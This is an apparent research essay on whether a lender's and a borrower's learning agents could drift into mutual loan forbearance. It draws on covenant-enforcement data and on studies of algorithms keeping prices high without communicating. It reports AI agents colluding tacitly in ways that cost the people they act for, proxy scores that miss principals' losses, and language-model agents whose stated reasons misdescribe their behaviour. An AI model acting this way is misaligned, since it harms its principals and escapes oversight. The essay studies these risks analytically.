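# Whether learning agents on opposite sides of repeated loans converge to mutual forbearance

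## What forbearance is, and what it would mean for two learning agents to settle into it

When a borrower breaks the terms of a loan, the contract entitles the lender to demand its money back or take collateral. Forbearance means the lender chooses not to, sometimes for a fee. It is common in lending to companies, where most breaches end in a waiver or a change of terms.

So far, loan officers have made these choices for lenders and company treasurers have made them for borrowers. AI agents, software that acts on someone's behalf, could take over both jobs. If a lender's agent and a borrower's agent dealt with each other for years, they might drift into a lasting pattern of waivers and extensions that suits both agents but loses money for the people on both sides. Pricing algorithms are a precedent, since they can learn to keep prices high without communicating. Whether the same thing can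 happen between a lender and a borrower is still unknown, and nobody has tested it directly.

### One loan, from signing to the due date

Suppose a company borrows $200 million for just under five years, at 1.5 percentage points over the benchmark interest rate. These were the median terms in *Lender Forbearance* (Bird, Ertan and colleagues, 2022), which followed 5,171 US loan packages between 1996 and 2008. The money often comes from a syndicate, a group of lenders in which one bank, the lead arranger, monitors the borrower for the rest. The contract contains covenants, conditions whose breach lets the lender demand repayment or new terms. In this example, one covenant caps the company's debt at four times its yearly earnings.

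Borrowers accept tight conditions like this one because they expect to bargain over them later, according to *The Role of Dynamic Renegotiation and Asymmetric Information in Financial Contracting* (Roberts, 2011). Roberts found from company filings that the two sides renegotiate the typical bank loan five times, or about once every nine months, and that each round significantly changes the price, maturity, amount and covenants.

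In the second year earnings fall and the ratio reaches 4.3. The company has not missed a payment, but it has breached the loan's terms, so the lender may now accelerate the loan, which means demanding full repayment at once.

Often the lender does nothing. The lead arranger may miss the breach, or see it and not tell the syndicate. This costs the borrower nothing, but the lender forgoes a fee and may weaken its own position. Inaction can support an argument that the lender has established a habit of not enforcing certain defaults, according to a note for lenders on JD Supra, a site for law-firm articles.

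In a waiver, the lender decides not to use the rights that the breach created. In the filings that Bird and colleagues collected, the fees that went with enforcement averaged 32 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), or $640,000 on a $200 million loan. The company pays these fees, so its shareholders bear the cost. An amendment rewrites the contract itself, perhaps raising the cap to 4.75 in return for a higher interest rate. An extra half a percentage point would cost the company $1 million a year. Under a forbearance agreement, the lender promises to hold off on enforcing its rights while the default stays on record, and usually gets the borrower to give up legal claims in exchange.

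Another possible outcome is full enforcement, in which the lender demands immediate repayment of the whole loan, the company cannot pay, and the lender seizes the collateral. Shareholders can lose everything, and the lender may do badly too. *Forbearance Agreements*, an article in the *Uniform Commercial Code Law Journal*, describes a weak market in which foreclosure often brought in far less than the debt, which gives both sides good reason to prefer a deal.

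If the company reaches the due date and still cannot repay, the lender can roll the loan over, replacing or extending it instead of collecting. According to the insolvency site DailyDAC, an amendment that moves the due date eliminates the default, and with it the lender's right to accelerate the loan or charge a penalty rate. The lender may lose money later, because it will recover less if the company's finances keep getting worse, but if the company recovers, it repays everyone. Economists call a rollover evergreening when the lender's motive is to avoid recognising a loss.

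Lenders appear to let most covenant breaches pass without consequences. Bird and colleagues used public accounts to work out when each borrower had crossed a covenant threshold, then checked whether the borrower disclosed a "material" violation, which US rules require when a breach has led to consequences such as fees or changed terms. They estimated that lenders enforced about 11% of breaches. This counts even a fee as enforcement, so the rate of outright seizure must be lower. The estimate is imprecise because contracts often define ratios in their own way, so some of the calculated breaches may not have been breaches under the contract. The rate was similar, at 13.4%, in the small set of loans with only standard definitions.

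Leniency also persisted. Lenders that had let a breach pass in the previous year were about 20 percentage points less likely to enforce the next one. This may be habit, or it may reflect how contracts define debt. A company whose contract defines debt in its favor would appear to breach and be forgiven every quarter, even if it never actually breached the contract.

### Whose money and whose score

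A principal is a party for whom someone else, the agent, makes decisions. Here the principals are the shareholders of the lender and the borrower, or the investors if the lender is a fund. Both agents are software, and each learns from a proxy reward, a measured score that can differ from the principal's true result. The true result is the money each principal has once the loans have ended, which may take years to become clear. A lender's agent might earn points for interest and fees and lose points for every default recorded that quarter. A borrower's agent might earn points for keeping its credit lines open.

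The same waiver can be good or bad for the principals. Two invented cases show the difference:

- **Efficient forbearance:** enforcement would bring the lender $140 million and the borrower's shareholders nothing, while a waiver would bring them, on average, $190 million and $40 million.
- **Collusive forbearance:** enforcement would bring $190 million and $30 million, while a waiver would bring $175 million and $15 million, and yet both agents score higher with the waiver.

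In the first case, a sound business is having a bad year. In the second, a division is losing cash, and enforcement would force the company to sell the division while it still has value. Forbearance is efficient if the two principals together do better than they would under enforcement. It is collusive only if both principals lose and both agents gain, and plenty of bad leniency doesn't meet that condition. If the lender loses $15 million by waiting and the borrower's shareholders gain $5 million, the waiver is wasteful but not collusive in this sense.

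The word "collusive" comes from the economics of competition, where tacit collusion means restraint that firms maintain without any agreement, typically because each expects the others to retaliate if it stops. Economists also use "mutual forbearance" when rival firms that meet in many markets compete less aggressively as a result, but a lender and a borrower are not rivals. Price collusion benefits the sellers' owners and harms their customers, whereas in the loan case the agents' own principals lose, so the problem is as much one of badly chosen scores as of collusion.

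### How a learning agent comes to value a waiver

The simplest kind of learner to reason about uses Q-learning. The agent keeps a running estimate of the long-run value of each action in each situation, and corrects the estimate after every reward:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s is the agent's present situation, or state, and a is the action it takes there. Q(s, a) is the current estimate of what that action is worth, and the arrow means that the right-hand side replaces that estimate. The reward that follows is r, and s′ is the next state. max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate among the actions a′ available in that next state. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on a reward one period later. The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, sets how far a single experience moves the estimate.

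Suppose a company that has paid on time breaches a loan term, and the lender's agent values enforcement at 10.2 points and a waiver at 10. The agent would normally enforce, but learners of this type sometimes act at random to explore, and this time it waives. The quarter's interest and fee bring a reward of 2, and the best action in the next state has a value of 12. With a discount factor γ of 0.95 and a learning rate α of 0.1, this outcome implies a value of 2 + 0.95 × 12 = 13.4 for the waiver. That is 3.4 above the old estimate, which therefore rises by a tenth of the difference, to 10.34. A waiver now ranks above enforcement, so the agent will waive by choice at the next such breach.

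The interests of the lender's shareholders enter this calculation only through r. If the score includes the eventual loss on a bad loan, that loss is discounted, so 100 points lost twenty quarters from now count as about 36 points today. If the score leaves the loss out, or if someone else's portfolio absorbs it, it doesn't count at all.

The formula also has no term for the other agent. The borrower's agent affects the lender's agent only by changing the rewards and states that follow each of the lender's actions. Because the borrower's agent is also learning, the same waiver may lead to different results from one year to the next. The standard proof that Q-learning finds the best policy assumes that the probabilities of rewards and next states stay fixed, so it doesn't cover two agents learning from their dealings with each other.

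A single loan renegotiated every nine months gives an agent only about five experiences, far too few for trial-and-error learning. Real agents would have to learn in a simulator or pool the experience of thousands of loans.

### The question, stated exactly

A lender's agent and a borrower's agent deal with each other over a long series of loans. In each period, both observe whether the borrower is within its covenants, in breach or at a due date, and what each agent did in the previous period. The lender's agent enforces, waives or rolls over, and the borrower's agent makes its own move. They exchange no messages, have no instructions to cooperate, and each learn only from their own reward. Does training lead them to a stable pattern in which the lender's agent keeps waiving and the borrower's agent keeps holding back, even where enforcement would have left both principals better off?

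For forbearance to be mutual, the borrower's agent must also be able to hurt the lender and hold back from doing so. It could default openly, stopping payment and forcing the lender to record a loss. It could refinance with another lender, so the current one loses the interest and fees. Or it could stay and refuse to pay for waivers.

The loan records suggest that a borrower's ability to leave its lender affects enforcement. Bird and colleagues found enforcement rates about 9 percentage points lower for borrowers with access to the bond market. But they also found rates 6.5 points higher for companies that had borrowed from the same lead arranger before, which counts against any simple account in which repeated dealing leads to leniency. They suggest that an established lender knows things about the borrower that outsiders don't, which makes it harder for the borrower to go elsewhere. A borrower's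 agent in that position gives up little by staying, so it has little to offer in return for a waiver.

A high waiver rate would not be enough to show that the agents had settled into mutual forbearance, because much forbearance is efficient. It also would not show why the waivers continue. The lender's agent might waive because it has learned that enforcement brings retaliation, or because it has tried enforcement so rarely that its estimate of the payoff is wrong. Ordinary loan records would look the same in both cases.

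### How far AI has entered corporate lending

By late 2026 AI does much of the work around these decisions. It reviews financial statements, flags covenant problems and helps draft the memoranda that credit committees rely on (Legal 500, *What AI Underwriting Means For Corporate Lenders*, 2026). Private credit funds, which lend investors' money outside the banking system, also use it to spot covenant risks (National Law Review, *AI in Private Credit*, 2026). A person usually still makes the final credit decision. Antal, a start-up that sells AI agents to private lenders, advertises in its launch announcement (Antal, 2026) that its agents collect documents, prepare conditional term sheets and handle servicing, while people keep control of approvals and overrides. Its first customers lend against property, not to corporations.

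However, a tool can influence credit decisions without formal authority over them. Legal 500 describes a hypothetical bank that buys a tool to put financial statements into a standard format. The tool starts to flag how close borrowers are to their covenant limits, then to draft parts of the credit memo. Soon the bank's risk ratings move with the tool's output, though nobody decided to give it a role in underwriting. The article also warns that too many poorly tuned alerts can make inaction normal. That inaction would be a kind of forbearance, but it would require neither learning nor a second agent.

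All this concerns the lender's side. A borrower's agent with authority over covenants and refinancing is still only an assumption. The generative tools that lenders now use are built on language models, which do not keep a table of values as a Q-learner does, so results from one kind of agent may not apply to the other.

On April 17, 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the guidance on quantitative models that US banks had followed since 2011. The new guidance is not enforceable. A footnote in the official text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), excludes generative and agentic AI models as "novel and rapidly evolving" and adds that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for whatever the document does not cover. The OCC's accompanying bulletin,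 *Model Risk Management* (2026), repeats the exclusion in its main text and promises a request for information on banks' use of AI.

It draws an odd line for learning agents. A Q-learner that only estimates the value of a waiver for a loan officer is arguably an ordinary model and within scope. If the same program grants the waiver itself, it starts to look agentic and falls out of scope.

The OCC partly filled the gap on November 4, 2026 with a framework for its examiners on "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. The framework creates no new requirements. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) lists real-time credit decisions among the uses that may draw closer attention. The most critical of the framework's four risk tiers covers systems with significant autonomy and a possible financial impact, according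 to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026). National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"* notes that a human reviewer who merely clicks a button may not count as oversight.

According to Greenberg Traurig, the framework raises the interactions between a bank's agents and counterparties' systems that the bank does not control, which is close to the case of two agents. It puts them under resilience, which concerns a bank's ability to detect and contain failures. But an agent that grants waivers a little too often to a borrower's agent that always pays its fees might never set off an alarm.

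## How pricing algorithms come to keep prices high without communicating

Most of the evidence that learning agents can settle into restraint without being told to comes from pricing. Two programs set prices for rival products, exchange no messages, and end up charging well above the competitive level. The parallel with loans is loose, since a lender and a borrower are not rivals, and economists would call collusion between them vertical. But in both settings an agent can take a gain now, by undercutting a rival or enforcing a loan, or hold back because that seems more profitable.

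### The 2020 duopoly

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulates a duopoly in which two Q-learners set prices. Each product costs 1 to make, and customers shift gradually towards the cheaper one. In every period, both programs simultaneously pick one of 15 prices, then see each other's price and collect their profit. Each program remembers only the last pair of prices, so it has 225 possible situations and, with 15 prices to choose from in each, 3,375 values to learn. The programs start by choosing at random and do so less often over time. Their discount factor is 0.95.

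Two benchmarks frame the results. At a price of about 1.47, neither firm could earn more by changing its own price alone. This is the Nash equilibrium of a single round, and it serves as the competitive outcome. A single owner of both products would charge about 1.92. The profit gain places the programs' average profit π between the two:

Δ = (π − π_Nash) / (π_monopoly − π_Nash)

Calvano and colleagues measured profit gain on a scale where 0 is competitive profit and 1 is full monopoly profit. They tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration, with 1,000 sessions for each, and the profit gain was between 0.70 and 0.90. It averaged 0.85 in the combination they studied most closely.

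High prices alone prove little, since the programs might not have learned that a lower price would be more profitable. So after training, Calvano and colleagues made one program undercut the other for a single period, then let both continue with the strategies they had learned. Where both had settled on a price of 1.78, the other program cut its price by about 13% in the next period, to roughly 1.54, whatever the size of the original cut. Prices then rose back, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut reduced the discounted profits of the firm that made it, typically by 3 to 4%. After a small cut, both programs lowered their prices further before raising them again, which is hard to explain as a drift back to the original price.

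At the midpoint of the settings, the programs learned slowly, taking 850,000 periods on average to settle. If each period were the nine months between renegotiations of a loan, that would be more than 600,000 years.

### A threat, or a shared mistake

Economists have two accounts of how such prices last, and a small example shows both. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, describe two firms that can charge either 2 or 0.5 and have no costs. Buyers purchase 3 units minus the lower price, all from the cheaper firm, or half from each if the prices match. One firm's profits are then:

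| | Rival charges 2 | Rival charges 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm charges 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Firm charges 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.625 |

In a single round the low price pays more whatever the rival does. Both firms would still be better off at 2.

In the older account, firms keep prices high through a reward–punishment strategy. Suppose each firm charges 2 until the other undercuts, and 0.5 forever afterwards. Undercutting earns a firm an extra 0.25 now but loses it 0.375 in every later period. A firm prefers to keep the high price if its discount factor is at least (1.25 − 1) / (1.25 − 0.625), or 0.4. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that gives this threshold for these payoffs. In the same model, if a rival notices only one undercut in five, the threshold rises to about 0.77, because most undercutting goes unpunished.

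Banchio and Mantegazza's own account, spontaneous coupling, does not require a threat. In a simple example, two Q-learners with no memory of past prices both charge 2 and have learned that this earns 1. Occasionally one of them charges 0.5 at random and earns 1.25, so its estimate for the low price gradually rises above its estimate for the high one. It then starts to undercut the other, which now earns nothing at 2 and soon switches to 0.5 as well.

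When both charge 0.5, each earns only 0.625, and its estimate for the low price falls. The estimate for the high price hardly moves, because the programs now charge 2 only in rare experiments, so it still reflects the time when both charged 2. Soon the high price looks better again, both return to it, and the cycle restarts. Each program makes this error because it has hardly any experience of charging the high price while the other charges the low one, and both make it at nearly the same time.

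Banchio and Mantegazza proved that this can last, using a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each hold $2 and may put it in a pool, which grows by a factor g between 1 and 2 before they split it equally. If g is 1.8, both earn $3.60 by contributing and $2 by keeping their money, but a player who keeps it while the other contributes earns $3.80. Keeping the money is always the better single move. Yet partial cooperation can persist, depending on where the estimates start, whenever the learners act at random less often than

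1 − √((2 − g)/g)

With g at 1.8, this is two-thirds of the time, whereas studies of Q-learning in games usually set random exploration at 10% or less. The proof assumes that both learners start with identical estimates and explore at the same rate. Simulations with different starting estimates looked similar. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) examines unequal exploration rates, but only through numerical simulation.

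Programs can avoid coupling by also updating, after each round, their estimate for the price they did not charge, using what it would have earned against the rival's actual price. While both firms charge 0.5, the high price would earn nothing, so the estimate for it falls sharply and the cycle cannot restart. Banchio and Mantegazza proved that learners that update this way find the move that pays more in a single round. A lender's agent would struggle to do the same, because once it has waived a breach, nobody observes what enforcement would have recovered. The agent would need a good model of the borrower to estimate that amount.

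### What changes when agents keep the same partner

Coupling implies that the same two learners must keep meeting. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (Arslan, Kim and Xiao, 2026) tested this by randomising which learners faced each other.

The experiment used Calvano and colleagues' market with 33 prices instead of 15. Four agents, A to D, traded in 16 two-seller markets at once for 8,000 rounds. In half of the runs, A always faced B and C always faced D. In the other half, the experimenters reshuffled the pairs at random about every 50 rounds. They also varied whether agents could see their rival's prices and whether they could send short messages. In every condition, a Q-learning table set the price. Each agent also had a small language model attached, but in these runs it could not override the table's preferred price. The messages carried no useful information.

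On September 8, 2026, before the first run that counted, the researchers registered their hypotheses, analysis method and a frozen copy of the code. The registered tests deserve more weight than the others, which the researchers chose or interpreted after seeing at least some of the data, or ran as unregistered follow-ups. The table uses the same profit scale as before, except in the two punishment rows, which show price steps summed over 25 rounds.

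| Comparison | Status | Estimate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Profit, same partner minus reshuffled | Registered, primary | +0.27 (0.20 to 0.35) |
| Punishment, same partner minus reshuffled | Registered | +1.48 (−1.50 to 4.75) |
| Profit, trained pairs after a swap of partners | Registered | −0.18 (−0.28 to −0.08) |
| Punishment, after hiding rivals' past prices from trained agents | Registered | −0.70 (−10.75 to 10.75) |
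| Profit at the end of training, rival's prices hidden throughout | Post hoc | +0.52 (0.42 to 0.62) |
| Profit at the end of training, rival's prices visible throughout | Post hoc | +0.15 (−0.13 to 0.46) |
| Profit, one permanent partner minus reshuffled | Exploratory | +0.23 (0.13 to 0.33) |
| Profit, about three permanent partners minus reshuffled | Exploratory | +0.05 (−0.07 to 0.17) |

The main result, that agents earn higher profits with a permanent partner, is solid for this market. It appeared in all twenty pairs of runs, and again in 25 further sets of runs with a plain Q-learner and no language model. All agents started at a profit level of 0.39. Where rivals' prices were hidden, permanent pairs rose above that level and reshuffled pairs fell below it, so rising prices account for only part of the gap.

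The test for punishment was inconclusive. Arslan and colleagues first had to correct the forced-deviation probe, because even a firm that isn't punishing its rival lowers its price after the rival does, as its most profitable reply. In cases where the rival could detect the cut, this reply accounted for between a third and a half of what the uncorrected probe would count as punishment. After the correction, the interval ran from slightly less punishment among permanent partners to an increase large enough for the researchers to consider important. They had planned the test with only about an even chance of detecting the smallest effect they cared about.

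When prices were hidden, agents could not see a price cut and so could not punish it, yet profits still rose with a permanent partner, and the gap lasted. In a longer run of a million rounds, permanent pairs ended at about 0.65 and reshuffled pairs at 0.06, close to competition. When prices were visible, the reshuffled pairs caught up, ending at 0.79 against 0.86 for permanent pairs. The high prices that permanent pairs reached with hidden prices were also not stable in the economist's sense. At 80% of the starting points, an agent could have cut its price and profited at once without the other responding.

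This is hard to reconcile with Calvano and colleagues' earlier finding that learners with no memory, which also cannot punish, earned only slightly more than competitive profits. The longer run used the earlier study's exploration schedule, so faster-fading exploration does not explain the discrepancy. Other differences could still explain it, such as the finer price grid or the newer experiment's use of agents that each learned from eight markets at once.

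The comparison of one partner with three came from a programming error. A follow-up was supposed to start with fixed pairs, but the code drew partners separately in each market and then kept them fixed, so each agent had about three permanent partners. Their prices were close to those of reshuffled agents. Having one partner therefore seems to matter more than having long relationships, although the interval is too wide to rule out a difference between three partners and constant reshuffling. Loans only partly fit the one-partner case, because a borrower may deal with one lead bank for years while that bank's agent deals with thousands of borrowers.

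Two follow-up results fit coupling as the explanation. The effect disappeared when there were only two agents, so that reshuffling returned the same partner, and it did not appear in learners that updated every price after each round. Permanent partners also developed more similar value tables than agents that had never been paired, but with hidden prices, about half of that similarity appeared even between such agents. Arslan and colleagues had written down predictions for these follow-ups in advance, and about half held. They conclude that the evidence is consistent with coupling but does not establish it, and that an agent with several partners may instead simply learn to respond to their average behaviour, which is more competitive.

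### Trading agents and the effect of noise

Informed traders in a financial market face a similar temptation. If they all trade cautiously on what they know, the price moves less against them and they earn more together, but each would gain by trading more aggressively. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, studied Q-learners in such a market. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) summarises the result as two separate ways the learners come to trade cautiously. When random trading by others adds little noise, the learners use trigger strategies, in which aggressive trading by one sets off aggressive trading by the other. When there is more noise, they trade cautiously because of a learning bias.

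The bias comes from bad luck with large orders. A trader's profit is the size of its order times the margin on each unit, and noise moves the margin, so profits vary most on large orders. Eventually a large order does badly by chance. The algorithm then lowers its profit estimate for orders of that size and stops placing them, so it never gets the results that would correct the estimate. Dou, Goldstein and Ji call this over-pruning.

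Tran and Yu's runs support the second route more clearly than the first. In a noisy market, their Q-learners went 86% of the way from competitive trading to a cartel's level of restraint. Yet when one was forced to trade more aggressively, the other did not react, and the deviation was profitable. Learners that cared only about the current period, which later punishment could not deter, traded even less aggressively. The restraint disappeared when the learners also updated their estimates for orders they had not placed. In a low-noise market, the rival did respond to the deviation, but too weakly to make it unprofitable.

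Recoveries from enforcing a loan are also uncertain, because they depend on market conditions and the quality of the collateral. A lender's agent could permanently stop enforcing after a few bad foreclosures early in training, or it could just as easily learn to enforce too often after a few bad waivers.

### Language models as pricing agents

Unlike an algorithm that starts from an empty table, a language model has been trained on text about price wars, and its operator tells it what to aim for. Keppo and colleagues put such agents into almost the same duopoly, using a 32-billion-parameter version of the open model DeepSeek-R1. Each round, the agents saw up to 100 past rounds and a discount factor, then set a price. Across ten runs, two patient agents settled after about 195 rounds at an average of $1.80, 22% above the competitive price. Agents told to consider only the present charged the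 competitive price.

Differences between the agents weakened the effect. Pairing a patient agent with a short-sighted one cut the markup to 10%. When only one of two patient agents could see the other's past prices, the markup was 7%. The agent without this data held its price at about $1.60, and the other learned to undercut it slightly. A language model paired with a Q-learner did not reach a stable outcome within 1,000 rounds, and prices ended 2 to 8% above the competitive level. The language model repeatedly used steady prices to signal cooperation, but this had no effect on the Q-learner.

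Differences between sellers did not always prevent high prices. A 32-billion-parameter model and a 14-billion-parameter one still reached a 21% markup, with the larger model setting the price and the smaller one following. Adding sellers did not lower prices steadily either. The markup was 36% with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five.

Keppo and colleagues repeated the main comparisons with GPT-5-mini, a more capable model from OpenAI. Unequal patience and unequal data again lowered prices, but too little to justify calling the collusion "fragile". Patient pairs charged 57% above the competitive price, and the markup was still 36% with unequal patience and 42% with unequal data. A plain instruction to avoid collusion lowered patient pairs' prices much more, almost to the cost of production.

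These experiments measure prices, so they cannot show whether agents keep prices high by punishing cheating. Tran and Yu designed their audit to test this. They copy a running market, force one agent in the copy to cheat for a single period, and compare how its rival behaves in the two markets. Both markets use the same random draws, so any difference comes from the cheating. They count a pair as enforcing high prices only if the rival's reaction exceeds an ordinary profitable reply and the cheating loses money.

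By this measure, the original Q-learning result holds up. A firm that only maximises its current profit responds to a rival's price cut with a cut 0.29 to 0.44 times as large. Q-learners in the duopoly responded to the cheater's price cut with one 1.3 times as large, and cheating was unprofitable.

Small language models that Tran and Yu trained by reinforcement learning were another matter, and what they learned depended on who they trained against:

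- **Against copies of themselves**, they learned a fixed markup close to the competitive one and ignored the rival's price.
- **Against a program that always copied their last price**, they learned to keep prices high, because every cut came back at them. They did not learn to punish. When two such agents met, they earned 1.5 times the competitive profit, yet either could have gained by cutting its price by 10%.
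- **Against a program that repeatedly undercut them**, they learned to match the cuts. Two of these agents earned about the same high profit as the pair above, and here a 10% cut usually drew a full response. It lost money in four of nine training runs.

Prices and profits alone would not distinguish the last two pairs. Even the enforcing pairs enforced weakly, since price cuts of up to 5% were still profitable. None of the language models discovered unaided the costly price war that would have stopped the undercutting program. They tried one only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 opportunities per run, so training had almost nothing to reinforce. Q-learners, which try every price and had thirty times as much experience, found the price war in 49 of 50 runs.

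Among nine prompted models without such training, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts, and it reached cartel-like prices in just two of eight sessions. Many of the others seemed to anchor on the numbers in the prompt. When Tran and Yu multiplied all prices by ten, which should not affect the results, six of seven results changed. The agents' statements were also a poor guide to their behavior, since several open models wrote about price wars but never started one. Keppo and colleagues' agents also explained their high prices as a way to avoid price wars, but given the audit, that explanation is weak evidence of a real threat to retaliate.

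### The sceptics' case

The main objection to this account is that high prices may result from bad learning. In an early example, Waltman and Kaymak (2008) trained Q-learners to choose how much to produce, and found that they held output down even when they had no memory and gave no weight to future profits. Calvano and colleagues noted that the Q-learners held output down more in those cases, where punishment was impossible or pointless. Tran and Yu list several later papers that trace high prices to the learning process, including *Artificial Collusion* by den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2026). If the objection is right, a firm that let its program explore properly would find the profitable price cut, and the high prices would end.

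Calvano and colleagues tested whether high prices reflected a failure to learn by comparing each program's profit with what it could have earned from the best possible reply to its rival's final strategy. The shortfall was usually under 0.5%, and its average never exceeded 1.2% at any setting. In the combination of settings they studied most closely, both programs ended up playing a best reply in about half of the sessions, and these sessions were just as profitable as the rest. With more exploration, such sessions became more common and prices stayed high. These results are hard to explain as a simple failure to learn, at least for agents that can see each other's prices.

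For agents that cannot punish each other's price cuts, the sceptics have the stronger case that high prices are a learning mistake. The hidden-price pairs in Arslan and colleagues' experiment were passing up profitable cuts, as were Tran and Yu's noisy-market traders. Such a mistake can persist. It lasted a million rounds in one case, and a permanent exploration rate of at least 5% reduced the effect of keeping the same partner only from 0.36 to 0.26, a difference within the margin of error. For the principals, the distinction between a mistake and a threat matters mostly for the remedy. Better estimates of the untried action would correct a shared mistake but would not undo a working threat, because an agent facing a threat already estimates that action's payoff correctly.

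A separate objection is that many algorithms don't end up colluding. Tran and Yu report that Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2024) found that agents using deep reinforcement learning, which replaces the table with a neural network, settle closer to competitive prices. When Arslan and colleagues removed the Q-learning table and trained the language model directly on its rewards, it priced close to the competitive level with or without a permanent partner. They also applied that training method to a simple table, which never reached a collusive pattern in 265 checks.

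However, keeping a collusive pattern is a different problem from finding one. When Arslan and colleagues installed a collusive pattern in advance, the same method maintained it in all 80 checks, as long as the agent acted with little randomness. With more randomness the pattern broke down, and the language model on its own stopped following it within 250 rounds. A lending agent trained on the records of human lenders, who let most breaches pass, might similarly start with a lenient pattern and never have to discover it.

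### Conditions that recur

When the threat of punishment keeps prices high, the algorithms' patience matters. As Calvano and colleagues lowered the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.35, the profit gain fell from more than 0.8 to 0.16, little more than the coarse price grid alone could produce. At discount factors below 0.35 the gain rose slightly again, which they attribute to a side effect on the speed of learning. Coupling does not require patience, so scoring a lender's agent on short-term results would not rule out every route to leniency.

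Having fewer firms also helps keep prices high. In Calvano and colleagues' study, the profit gain dropped to 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four. The exception is Keppo and colleagues' three-seller market, where prices rose.

An agent has to see a deviation to punish it, and noise makes that harder. In Calvano and colleagues' study, large random swings in demand lowered the profit gain to 0.70. Yet the effect of a permanent partner lasted longest where agents could not see each other's prices. A lender's agent would have only a partial view, since it sees missed payments and reported ratios but not how hard the borrower is trying.

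The condition that best fits lending is that agents learn only from the action they took. Both coupling and over-pruning involve this condition, and in each case the restraint disappeared once the learners had reliable estimates for the other actions.

The pricing experiments differ most from lending in how similar their agents are. Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners still kept prices high when their costs were unequal, with a profit gain of 0.71 at the widest cost gap tested. The language models were more sensitive to differences in patience and data, and did worst when the other agent used a different learning method. But even the least similar agents in these experiments were both sellers choosing from the same kind of price list. A lender's agent and a borrower's agent would have different actions and different scores, and one's gain from a waiver need not rise with the other's.

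## When leniency pays both agents and costs both principals

Collusive forbearance, unlike price collusion, costs the agents' own principals money, so each principal would want to stop it if it found out. Two agents whose scores matched their principals' true results might fall into collusive forbearance by mistake, but neither would gain from it. It can last as a deal that suits both agents only if both scores differ from those true results. If only the lender's agent has a faulty score, it lends too generously in the ordinary way, which costs the lender's shareholders money and usually benefits the borrower's.

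### Scores that miss the loss

A loan's true result comes too late to be much use in training, so a lender would more likely score its agent on quarterly figures such as reported arrears, fees and the volume of loans outstanding. Rolling over a loan that the borrower cannot repay improves all three, because it keeps the loan out of arrears, earns a fee and keeps the balance on the books. None of these figures shows the loss that is building up. Human loan officers are judged on some of the same figures.

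The borrower's agent might earn points for cash in hand and for each quarter in which the company avoids default. Both usually serve the shareholders. But the agent earns the same points for cash whether the company is saving it for a good investment or about to spend it on a failing division, and a company can lose value for years without defaulting. Shareholders sometimes do best if the company sells a business while a buyer will still pay for it, but an agent that earns points for survival has no reason to suggest a sale.

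### When the borrower's shareholders lose too

Delay usually benefits shareholders, so their loss is harder to establish than the lender's. They keep the gain if the company recovers, while the lender bears most of the loss if it doesn't. Suppose a company owes $200 million and would sell for $210 million today. Waiting leads to one of two equally likely values. Figures in this invented example are in millions of dollars.

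| Choice | Company's value | Lender gets | Shareholders get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforce now | 210 | 200 | 10 |
| Wait, with a real chance of recovery | 260 or 140 | 170 on average | 30 on average |
| Wait, with little chance of recovery | 216 or 144 | 172 on average | 8 on average |

Waiting wastes money in both cases, but the borrower's shareholders lose only when there is little chance of a real recovery and the company is still worth more than its debts. Evergreening loans to companies that owe far more than they are worth is therefore not collusive in this sense, because it costs the lender's shareholders money but the borrower's shareholders have nothing left to lose.

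Fees add to the shareholders' loss. Paying the average fee of 0.32% at each of five renegotiations would cost a company $3.2 million on a $200 million loan, about a third of the $10 million that enforcement would have left its shareholders in the example. Shareholders can lose more from spending that a stricter lender would have stopped. In *Creditor Control Rights, Corporate Governance, and Firm Value*, Nini, Smith and Sufi found that after violating a covenant, companies immediately made fewer acquisitions, cut capital spending, debt and payouts, and replaced their chief executives more often. Their amended loan contracts were also stricter. Operating results and share prices then improved, and Nini and colleagues concluded that creditors' actions raised the value of the average violating company.

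*Creditor Control Rights and Resource Allocation within Firms* used US Census Bureau data to trace the cuts to individual sites. Job losses, sales and closures fell mostly on side businesses and on sites that were doing badly. An unconditional waiver could keep these projects going.

*Creditor Control Rights and Resource Allocation within Firms* contrasts early work by Beneish and Press (1993), which found violations costly to shareholders, with later studies in which lenders' control raised shareholder value by restraining managers. Some of the improvement after a breach might have happened without lenders' intervention, since companies tend to breach when business is at its worst. The lenders in these studies also seem to have mostly used their rights to impose conditions, not to seize the company, so the results provide little evidence about the harshest enforcement.

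### Collusion against a third party

*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulates collusion between parties at different levels of a market. An online marketplace has one platform, six sellers and an AI agent that shops for consumers. The platform chooses whether to rank products by quality, by sellers' bids for a good position, or by a mix of the two. It can also award badges and place decoys. Each seller chooses a bid and how aggressively to tune its product description to the shopping agent. The platform and the sellers use Q-learning.

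The shopping agent does not learn. It gives each product a score,

U = 0.15 × quality − 0.30 × price + bias

and is more likely to choose products with higher scores. The bias for the top position alone adds 1.30, whereas differences in quality and price move the score by only about 0.15. Affonso based these biases on experiments in which language models strongly favoured products near the top of a list.

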